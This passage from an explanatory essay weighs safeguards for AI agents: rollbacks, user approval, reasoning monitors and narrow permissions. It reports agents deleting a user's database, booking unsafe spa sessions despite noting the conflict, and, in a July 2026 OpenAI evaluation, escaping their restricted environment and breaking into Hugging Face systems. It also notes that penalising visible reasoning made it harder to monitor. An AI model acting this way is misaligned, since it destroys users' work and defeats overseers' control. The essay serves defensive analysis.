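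Reversibility is valuable because nobody has to predict the mistake. Lemkin got his data back even though neither he nor Replit had prepared for that deletion. But a rollback discards good work done after the checkpoint, and many actions can't be undone. Matplotlib's maintainer could not make people forget the blog post, and restoring a database doesn't retrieve a copy that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

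Requiring the user's approval is the natural safeguard for irreversible steps. The SEAM results are discouraging about asking the agent to check itself, but Zhou and colleagues did not test asking the user. A user who sees only "Confirm the spa booking for Mei Lin?" will probably agree, because she may not know about the pregnancy or the temperature. A request that includes both facts lets her make an informed decision.

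The agents often stated the conflict in their reasoning, which could supply those facts. A separate program could watch for such statements and pause the booking until the user responds. Developers would have to be careful about training an agent to avoid these pauses. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor.

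Frequent requests would also cause the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. Someone who has approved a hundred safe bookings is unlikely to read the next one closely. Each SEAM task has only one irreversible step, so one request per task would be enough. But an agent that performs hundreds of tasks a day would still need to limit its requests to the more serious tasks.

Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. They suit the failures that Jones and colleagues found, because an agent with access to one folder can't empty the others, even if it misreads a request to clean up. They help less when an agent can do harm with the permissions its job requires. An agent that books spa sessions needs permission to book them, so narrow permissions can't stop it from booking the wrong one for Mei.

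Unlike MCAS, some software agents look for ways around their permissions, so the permissions also have to withstand these attempts. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got out of their restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. This supports Mitchell's concern about agents that can write and run their own code. However, the evaluation ran without OpenAI's product safeguards, and Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the company found a hundredfold reduction when it added them. They caution that the safeguards were tested together in one setting, so the result doesn't show which ones worked. Even after such a reduction, a company that runs very large numbers of agents should expect some to exceed their permissions, and it should keep its backups where no agent has access.
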